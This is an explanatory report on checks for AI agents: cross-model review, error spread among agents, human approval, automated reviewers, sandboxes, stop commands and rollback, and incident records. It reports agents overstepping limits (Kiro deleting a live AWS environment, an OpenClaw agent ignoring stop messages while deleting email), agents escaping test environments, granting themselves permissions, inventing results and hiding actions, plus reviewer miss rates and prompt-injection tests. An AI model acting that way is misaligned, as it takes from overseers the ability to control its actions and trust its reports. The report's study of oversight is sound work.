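*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine kinds of task. One model answered a question, and another accepted or rejected the answer. The gain from checking is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If 70% of all answers are right and 85% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, and tended to be largest when the checker came from a different family of models. The more the two models' answers resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

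Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older families. Checks helped more with Sudoku and mathematics than with factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

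Song tested reviews of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by a fresh copy and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

The extra errors may have been found more because the added reviewer was better than because it was a different model. On the pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another company, did no better than the copies, although its findings overlapped less with theirs. The other companies' models also raised some false alarms of their own, often by claiming that a real tool or feature did not exist.

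Song's records give further reasons to doubt the size of the gain. The copies' results varied widely from run to run, and the same model produced both the text and the planted errors. A program matched each review to the list of errors partly by shared Korean keywords. In the main comparison, 20 of the first copy's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that the copy found.

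Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used errors that arose naturally. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, and each then reviewed both sets of programs. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version, which hidden tests then marked as right or wrong.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
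|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired almost two-thirds of its own wrong programs, so review by a copy can be well worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing overall from reviewing itself. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it had already caught most of the errors a reviewer could find, since it took more than twice as long to write each program. Their suggestion fits Lu and colleagues' explanation for reasoning models.

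When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired as many as Claude did but broke ten more. In one case, it replaced a working method with a new one that failed. Much of this harm happened because the reviewer could rewrite the programs. A reviewer that could only flag problems would not have broken any, although someone would have had to deal with its false alarms. Similarly, the shop could let its reviewer hold a refund for a clerk but not issue a different one.

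### What changes in a live service

Errors are much rarer in most live services than in these tests. Every piece in Song's experiment contained five planted errors, while the shop's agent gets perhaps one refund in a hundred wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong refunds and wrongly stops 5% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 refunds, the reviewer stops 60 wrong ones and 495 correct ones. The clerk who examines them sees about eight correct refunds for every wrong one, and may start approving them without looking.

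Laboratory tests also tend to give the reviewer accurate information, so their scores leave out the joint failures that a wrong entry in a shared database can cause. But a live reviewer can often run a program's tests, which would probably have saved some of the 13 programs that GPT-5.5 broke.

Test results may therefore be too high or too low for a particular service. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of a judge and the model it judges on cases with known answers. For the shop, those cases should include many correct refunds as well as wrong ones, to show how many correct refunds each reviewer would delay.

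### How one error spreads through a group

To study how errors spread, researchers place one error in a group of cooperating agents and compare the result with a run without the error. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) expresses the outcome for a chain of agents as a ratio, which is below one if the error fades along the chain and above one if it grows.

Many errors seem to fade. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a single false statement in several widely used systems of cooperating agents, and in most settings a plain falsehood had almost no effect on the final result. When agents did accept a falsehood, it did more damage if it started with an agent in a central position. Late corrections worked less well because other agents had already built on the false statement.

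According to the same paper, an error initially grows if its transmission rate, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds the rate at which they correct it. If every agent reads the same number of others, that number is the measure. Suppose each of eight agents reads the other seven, and a falsehood passes along each link at a rate of 0.1 per round. The product is 0.7, so the error grows unless the agents correct it at a higher rate. If each agent reads only two others, any correction rate above 0.2 prevents this growth.

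But fewer connections don't always help. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) made some agents faulty in groups with three structures. Accuracy fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, 10.5% in a flat group and 23.7% in a chain. A chain has few connections, but each agent depends on what the previous one passed on, and no agent oversees the whole. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the sizes of these drops are probably out of date, although the order was the same for both models.

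Agents that never communicate can't pass errors to each other, but their errors may still add up. If ten agents each do one part of a job and all the parts must be right, the job fails up to ten times as often as a single part. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among separate agents and 4.4 under a central coordinator. In its simplified model, the coordinator would have to catch about three-quarters of the errors to produce that difference.

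It is less clear how much such factors matter for a system's overall performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations of agents on six benchmarks, and its measure of error amplification did not significantly predict their performance. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) shows that an error's effect depends on where it enters, which agent's output the system uses, and which agents communicate with each other, so a single factor may be too crude.

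Independent verification seems to be the most direct defence, if somebody acts on the result. *From Spark to Fire* added a layer that records where each claim came from, checks doubtful claims and withdraws false ones. This contained errors well, but detection without rollback or isolation did not contain them reliably. In the shop, staff would have to remove the bad note about "last order" and restart the instances that had read it, because a warning beside the note would not be enough. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends tracking the source of each claim.

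Discussion among agents is a less dependable defence. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that debate between models does not consistently produce better answers than a simple vote. Larger models may be worse than smaller ones at resisting each other's errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that larger models reached almost complete consensus with very little correction, while smaller models stayed more independent.

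Running some of the agents on a different model should help, since Lu and colleagues found that models accept fewer wrong answers from models unlike themselves. But the models in that study judged single answers. An agent in a long conversation also sees other agents repeat a claim, and the repetition may persuade it whatever model it runs on.

### Traits passed on through training data

An error can also pass from one model to another through training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then generated unrelated text, such as continuations of a list of numbers. When the researchers trained a "student" model on that text, the student sometimes acquired the trait. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o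 and the GPT-4.1 models.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of further training that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If this is right, developers who train all of a model's weights may have less to worry about.

The experiments suggest that deleting every conversation with a wrong refund might not be enough to keep the shop's new model from inheriting the error, because the remaining conversations could still carry the tendency that caused it. The developer would also have to test the new model for the error. However, the experimenters deliberately gave the teacher a fairly strong trait, so a habit of misreading "last order" might not pass on as easily.

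## Measurements of the checks: approval, automated review, limited access, stopping and undoing

A second model is only one of the possible checks on an agent's actions in a working system. Before an action takes effect, a person may have to approve it, a program may review it, or the agent may lack the access it needs. Afterwards, someone can still stop the agent or undo what it did. Most of the measurements come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer. In one test with more than a thousand people, participants caught about one dangerous command in seven. An automated reviewer did much better on the same commands, but in another test it missed most of the harmful actions that followed from ambiguous requests.

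### Human approval

The simplest check is an approval prompt, in which the scaffold pauses the agent, shows the user the next action and waits for a yes or no. This can catch any error the user can recognise from the prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default.

Claude Code users approve almost every command they are asked to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands.

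Planting a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

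The automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught six of those. Using both checks would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people working on their own projects may check more carefully. Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the automated alternative. The study reports no false-alarm rate for people. In ordinary use, users reject 3% of prompts, but that figure includes both dangerous commands and harmless ones they didn't want.

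Frequent approval prompts can drive people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off altogether.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. They may pay closer attention to a plan because it comes once and describes the whole task. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so this rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

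### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Doctors face a similar task when an AI system proposes a diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion too readily, even against one's own correct judgement.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. Of the 40 cases, 12 came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Special trust in machines may not be the reason, because in an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI.

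AI advice can still help on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

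In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so someone already inclined to change their mind may have rated a source more generously.

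Two studies report much lower rates, partly because they divide by all assessments, including those where the AI was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments by pathology experts, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it seemed to make the errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted an AI error in 0.2% of observations. By the same count, the physicians in the skin disease study gave in to wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%. But the miss rate of the check is 35%, because they gave in on 17 of the 48 decisions where their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong.

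Explanations do not reliably protect people from wrong AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. For the shop, this suggests that the clerk should read the customer's message and the delivery record, and choose an item, before seeing which one the agent chose. That would probably help, but the physicians also answered first and still abandoned a third of the correct answers that the system contradicted.

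### Automated review before an action

An automated reviewer takes the person's place at the prompt. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. It works in this order:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
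2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because users can inspect them later with version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. A model reads any other action and gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.
5. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the scaffold hands the decision to the user.

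The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the decision. But the reviewer is also a Claude model, so it may make some of the same errors as the agent.

Anthropic's self-reported figures are much better than those from the one independent test in the table.

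| Test | Who reported it | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% (in 10,000 ordinary actions) |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% | Not given |
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Anthropic | 11% | Not given |
| Artificial attacks made with Apollo Research, after repairs | Anthropic | 7% | Not given |
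| 253 actions from ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% | 31.9% (of those reviewed) |

The 17% is based on so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

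*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests in which the aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not. Of the resulting actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the reviewer didn't check. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check. Ji and colleagues point out that their requests were unlike ordinary use, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But the laptop refund also began with an ambiguous request, and a deployer whose customers write that way can't rely on Anthropic's lower figures.

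A reviewer's false-alarm rate determines whether people will tolerate it. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewer with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate blocks about 8 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. This is acceptable if the agent usually finds another way to finish its task. At a false-alarm rate of 31.9%, the reviewer would block about 3,200 safe actions, and users would soon look for a way to bypass it.

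Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, a model found an action that harmed a live system and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide malicious instructions in web pages and files. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without any review, so nearly all of the protection came from the models. The effect of review is easier to see in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. However, the two modes may differ in more than the review, and a competitor of OpenAI paid for the test.

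### Reviewing effects instead of commands

A reviewer that reads only the command may be unable to tell whether it is dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another a settings file makes it delete the source code and its history.

The Caper system saves a copy of the agent's working environment, disconnects the environment from the network and runs the command there. A model then reads a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempted connections, and compares it with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

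Wu and colleagues tested it on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of legitimate requests that cause harm if carried out carelessly. They also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file, each paired with a matching task in which the tool is harmless.

| Check | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
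| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |

Most of the difference came from the report of effects. The same reviewing model blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins with the report and 61.8% without it. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm at least as much as observing them, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The trial run added about half a second to each approved command.

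Wu and colleagues designed both the system and the hidden-harm tasks, and ran each task only once per system, so the margins may be smaller if others repeat the tests. The idea still suits the shop well. Before any money is sent, the scaffold could work out that a request will send £600 to a customer for a laptop that has not arrived, and show the reviewer that description instead of an order number.

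### Limited access and the AWS outage

A limit on access works even when the judgement behind an approval or review is wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code starts with read-only permission and can write only in the folder where the user started it. An optional sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, also restricts its access to files and the network.

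Such limits mainly contain errors. An agent in a sandbox can still ruin the files inside it, as the tools in the hidden-harm tasks did, but it can't reach the company's other systems if the isolation holds. A miss rate is less meaningful for a limit than for a reviewer, because a correct limit stops every action outside it, while a wrong one lets the same action through every time. It is more useful to measure how often people set limits wrongly. Strict limits are also inconvenient. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that tasks requiring the network break the isolation, which tempts users to remove it.

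An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows what can happen when the limits on an agent's access are set wrongly. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a live system. The *Financial Times* reported a 13-hour interruption. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds from the same report that the agent had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review its changes.

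In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

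The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts of the cause mostly describe different steps in the same sequence of events. The misconfigured role was a threat because it gave the agent more access than intended. If the newspaper's sources are right, the error was Kiro's decision to delete the environment. Amazon did not say in its rebuttal what Kiro did. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but an engineer might not have chosen that repair.

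Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays Amazon's explanation that its AI tool Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the employee had broader permissions than expected. Neither of these checks, the authorisation request and the access limit, brought in a second person. The request would have gone to an engineer who had apparently left the agent to work alone. The access limit applied to the employee's role, so it could not stop the agent once that role's permissions were too broad.

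Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This adds a more independent check, but its value depends on what the second engineer sees. An engineer should find it easy to question a request to delete a live environment if it arrives on its own, but much harder if it is the sixtieth prompt of the day.

### Stop commands and the OpenClaw case

A person can try to stop an agent that is acting wrongly. How well this contains the error depends on how many more actions the agent takes before it stops. An agent that deletes two emails a second will delete another 180 if stopping it takes a minute and a half.

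In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that her instruction to wait for approval had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the scaffold shortens a long context so that the model can continue. She said her instruction was lost in the process.

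The agent then deleted hundreds of emails. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she posted screenshots of the stop messages it had ignored. She stopped it by running to the computer that hosted it and ending its processes.

The first check was her instruction to wait, which existed only as text in the agent's context. The agent could delete mail throughout, so nothing prevented it from doing so once that text was gone. Her stop messages were also only text. Ending the processes on the computer worked because it didn't depend on the model following an instruction.

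The weeks of successful testing could not have revealed the fault, because the small inbox never filled the context. CrowdStrike's tests similarly missed a defect because they all used the wildcard that hid it. The agent's own repair was also weak, because the approval rule it told Yue it had saved in its memory as a hard rule was still text. A mail tool that could only mark messages for deletion would have protected her inbox even after compaction.

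Claude Code's scaffold automatically ends a run if the automated reviewer has blocked too many actions and no person is available to ask. There do not seem to be miss rates for stops that people order, as there are for reviewers. A deployer could measure its own miss rate by ordering stops at random moments in test runs and counting the actions that still follow.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. If an agent deletes an environment and someone stops it before it recreates that environment, the service stays down. For such tasks, the deployer needs to decide in advance whether a stopped agent should freeze the work, finish the current step or restore the earlier state.

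### What can be undone

Backups and rollback mitigate harm that the earlier checks let through. They work only on what the deployer controls.

| Consequence | What an undo can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edit to a file under version control | The earlier version | Little, if someone notices soon |
| Deleted records | Everything up to the last surviving backup | Later work, unless the agent left another copy |
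| Wrong refund in the midnight queue | The full amount, until midnight | Nothing |
| Sent message | Nothing, though a correction can follow | The recipient's knowledge of it |
| Leaked password | Nothing, though staff can replace it | Whatever someone did with it first |
| Hours without a service | Nothing | The customers' losses |

The YoloFS results in the table above measure the value of undoing fairly directly. The system lets each command run, then shows the agent a summary of the changes, which the agent can reverse. Undoing worked well when the agent used it. Wu and colleagues found that the agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, over a third of the total, and 33 of those ended in harm.

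On SABER, where some tasks involve leaked secrets, YoloFS left slightly more harm than no check, 21.2% against 19.7%. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, and the two conditions ran in different scaffolds. But the lack of improvement fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

This is a good reason to be strictest with actions that cannot be reversed. Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Another approach is to make more actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or keeping deleted messages in a bin for thirty days. The shop's midnight queue already does this for refunds.

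Undoing can add to the harm. Restoring yesterday's backup reverses a bad deletion but also erases a day of good orders. An agent that tries to repair its own damage may also leave people with a harder problem. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), a reliability engineer, responds to a proposal that AI agents should deal with faults in live services first and call a person only when they fail. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases but worries about difficult ones, in which the agents make several failed repairs before anyone joins in. People must then understand the original fault and everything the agents changed, possibly while the agents are still changing things. This is a prediction, but the crew who reprogrammed their flight computer while the aircraft drifted off course made a similar mistake.

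### Harm that builds up over a sequence

Huang discusses several ways to catch harm that comes from the combined outcome of many approved operations. They include tools in which the user approves a desired end state before the agent writes any code, and a Google DeepMind proposal to give an agent a task only if its outcome can be verified automatically.

The AWS outage is a weak example of the problem. Deleting a live environment does harm in a single operation, even if the agent rebuilds it afterwards, so one approval prompt that reached an attentive person could have prevented the outage. The agent's role permitted the deletion, but Huang argues more convincingly that nobody had authorised the agent to judge that deletion was the right repair.

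The OpenClaw case fits better, because losing hundreds of emails is serious even though losing one is usually trivial. But Yue had forbidden the agent to delete anything without her agreement, so the first deletion was already an error. A scaffold that enforced her rule would have stopped the agent there, without checking the whole sequence of actions.

Enforcing the rule one email at a time, however, would have given Yue several hundred prompts, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after their first fifty prompts. This is probably the best evidence for Huang's conclusion, though for a different reason. Well-designed checks on single operations may still fail because there are too many of them. One list of proposed deletions, with a button to approve it, would have needed much less of her attention.

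Limits on totals help when no single action looks wrong. If the shop caps each refund at £100, the cap stops the £600 laptop refund but not sixty wrong £30 refunds a day, which cost £1,800. A second rule could pause the refund tool when the day's total reaches twice its usual level. This rule would also pause refunds on the first day of a product recall, so the shop would need a clerk to check the reason and lift the limit.

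## Records of many incidents: service logs, databases and reports required by law

A shop can spot trouble in its own refund totals, but it needs records of other people's incidents to learn what usually goes wrong with AI systems and what usually fixes it. Engineers, news editors and legal departments keep such records, but each group leaves out something different, and none of the records gives an error rate.

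| Record | Who writes it | What it contains | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal service tickets | Engineers on call | Symptoms, causes, repairs and times | Wrong answers that nobody noticed |
| Public status pages | The company that runs the service | Times of an outage and the services affected | Causes and losses to users |
| Public databases | Editors, volunteers and software that scans the news | Who suffered harm, and how | Private failures and technical causes |
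| Reports required by law | The developer or provider | Serious harm and its likely cause | Small harms and most near misses |

### Tickets inside Microsoft

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident tickets from June 2020 to February 2024. In this study, an "incident" is a fault in the service, whether or not it harmed anyone. The researchers found hundreds of thousands of tickets linked to generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). They studied causes and repairs in a much smaller set of severe incidents for which engineers had written a detailed analysis. The paper omits the exact numbers because of company policy.

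Of the severe incidents, 49.8% involved slow or failing service, and 35.7% involved failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned an answer without an error message, but the answer was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. The laptop refund would belong in this last group, and a monitor that only counts error messages would miss it.

The most common causes were infrastructure, such as worn-out processors or network faults (27.2%), wrong settings (24.5%) and bugs in code (21.5%). Customers' incorrect use caused 14.1% and operators' mistakes 12.7%. No category covers bad tendencies in the weights, perhaps because on-call engineers record what they can repair. But some errors that seem to come from the model start elsewhere. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a faulty processor makes a model produce gibberish.

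Incidents most often ended when engineers improvised a fix (22.4%), the service recovered by itself (19.7%) or engineers rolled back a change (15.2%). Only 7.6% of repairs changed the code, although bugs had caused about three times as many incidents. Under time pressure, engineers restore the service first, so the fault may remain after the ticket closes.

People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents before any monitor did, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI services' monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Chen and colleagues point out that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Incidents that people reported were more likely to go to the wrong team first and took longer to resolve. On average, AI incidents took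 72% longer to resolve than incidents in the other services.

The 38.3% is a share of only the incidents that a person or a monitor noticed. A model's wrong answer produced no ticket if neither a customer nor a monitor caught it, so the true share that monitors missed must be higher.

A later study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), found that people played a smaller role in detecting incidents. It analysed 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs models for customers, and monitors detected about 74% of them. This figure isn't comparable with Chen and colleagues' 38.3%, which covers incidents of every severity and a different set of services, so the difference may not mean that monitoring had improved.

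About 96% of the 156 incidents affected only one endpoint, the network address through which customers reach a model. Ranganathan and colleagues take this as a sign of effective containment. It is good evidence that faults rarely spread between endpoints, but one endpoint can serve many customers, and a fault there would have affected all of them at once.

Both studies assigned each incident a single cause. Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent cause, and Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared earliest in the ticket's summary. An incident caused by a bad setting and a code bug together counts under only one of them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many incidents a particular fix would have prevented.

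### What status pages show

Outsiders can't read a company's incident tickets, but most large providers announce outages on a public page. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers these announcements for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. The median time to resolve an incident was around one hour for each service, and over 90% of incidents ended within ten hours.

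An incident's official duration starts when the company says it is investigating. On 10 April 2024, complaints about ChatGPT began to rise at around 17:30. OpenAI started investigating at 17:56, identified the cause at 20:39, had a fix in place ten minutes later and declared the incident over at 20:56. The official duration of three hours therefore omits nearly half an hour of trouble at the start. Finding the cause took almost all of the three hours, which was unusual. On average, ChatGPT incidents took about 40 minutes for finding the cause and more than an hour and a half each for repairing the fault and checking the repair.

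Services from the same company often failed together. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. Chu and colleagues found no such link between companies, and suggest that users keep a second provider as a backup. This should work well against outages but less well against wrong answers, because models from different companies share many of their errors.

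Only 6.15% of the reports included a postmortem, the company's account of what happened and why. More recently, Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, combined 8,189 reports on 30 AI and cloud providers from January 2025 to October 2026, and also found that most vendors' status reports (95%) gave no root cause. When AI companies stated a cause, the most common was a fault at a cloud supplier (27%), followed by a new release or a changed setting (20%). These cases may be unrepresentative, since a company is probably more willing to name a supplier's fault than its own.

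Status pages also leave out how an outage affects users. Wu measured one effect among people who run automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption to AI coding services, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, while programs already running traded as usual.

### Databases that depend on the news

Public databases are the main source on harm to people outside the company. Most can include only what somebody has made public. The definition used by the AIAAIC Repository, a collection of AI and algorithmic controversies, covers an event "that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues. The OECD draws its incidents from news articles and plans to add direct submissions and court rulings, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.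 The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but its editors depend largely on press coverage.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by risk, severity and possible cause. It contains no incidents of its own, so a trend that appears in both sources is only one piece of evidence. MIT warns in the tracker's notes that the reports are voluntary and uneven in quality.

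The tracker's trends are shares of all reported incidents. Between 2021 and 2025, MIT found a rising share linked to fraud and manipulation and a falling share caused by systems that lacked capability or robustness. The falling share could appear even if the systems didn't improve. If reports of incapable systems stay at 60 a year while all other reports grow from 40 to 240, the share falls from 60% to 20%. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reports. News outlets are more likely to cover a faked video of a politician than a wrong refund.

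News reports give especially little information about causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) note in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed. They had experts infer likely technical causes from public reports and marked each label as "known" or "potential".

Expert labour is scarce, so Mylius proposed in a 2024 course project using language models to infer the causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe his method as fault-tree analysis. A fault tree starts with the harm and works down through its possible causes, joined by "and" where several must coincide and by "or" where any one is enough. For the laptop refund, the top of the tree is the lost £600, which required a wrong refund request *and* no check that stopped it. The wrong request could have come from a misread message *or* a mistyped order number.

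A news story about the case would probably mention the customer and the money, but not the manager's ban on follow-up questions. A language model might still suggest such a ban, because it would plausibly explain why the agent didn't ask. An investigator could then check for a ban in the logs and documents that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping. But if a researcher counted the causes in thousands of such trees, the totals would partly reflect which plausible causes the language model tends to suggest.

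Models may be better suited to the more modest task of classifying the content of reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that processed every report in the AI Incident Database. Sidhu and colleagues observe that none of the classification schemes hosted by the database has covered all of it, so the tool fills a gap, provided someone checks a sample of its labels.

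### Developers' logs of their own agents

Developers' logs contain events that never reach the press. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026 using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, while others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

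This definition excludes an honest misreading like the laptop refund. It also doesn't require harm, so some of the 44 would count as near misses in a database that requires harm. The 44 are evidence that such behaviour occurs at several leading companies, but we can't tell how often because nobody has published the total number of runs.

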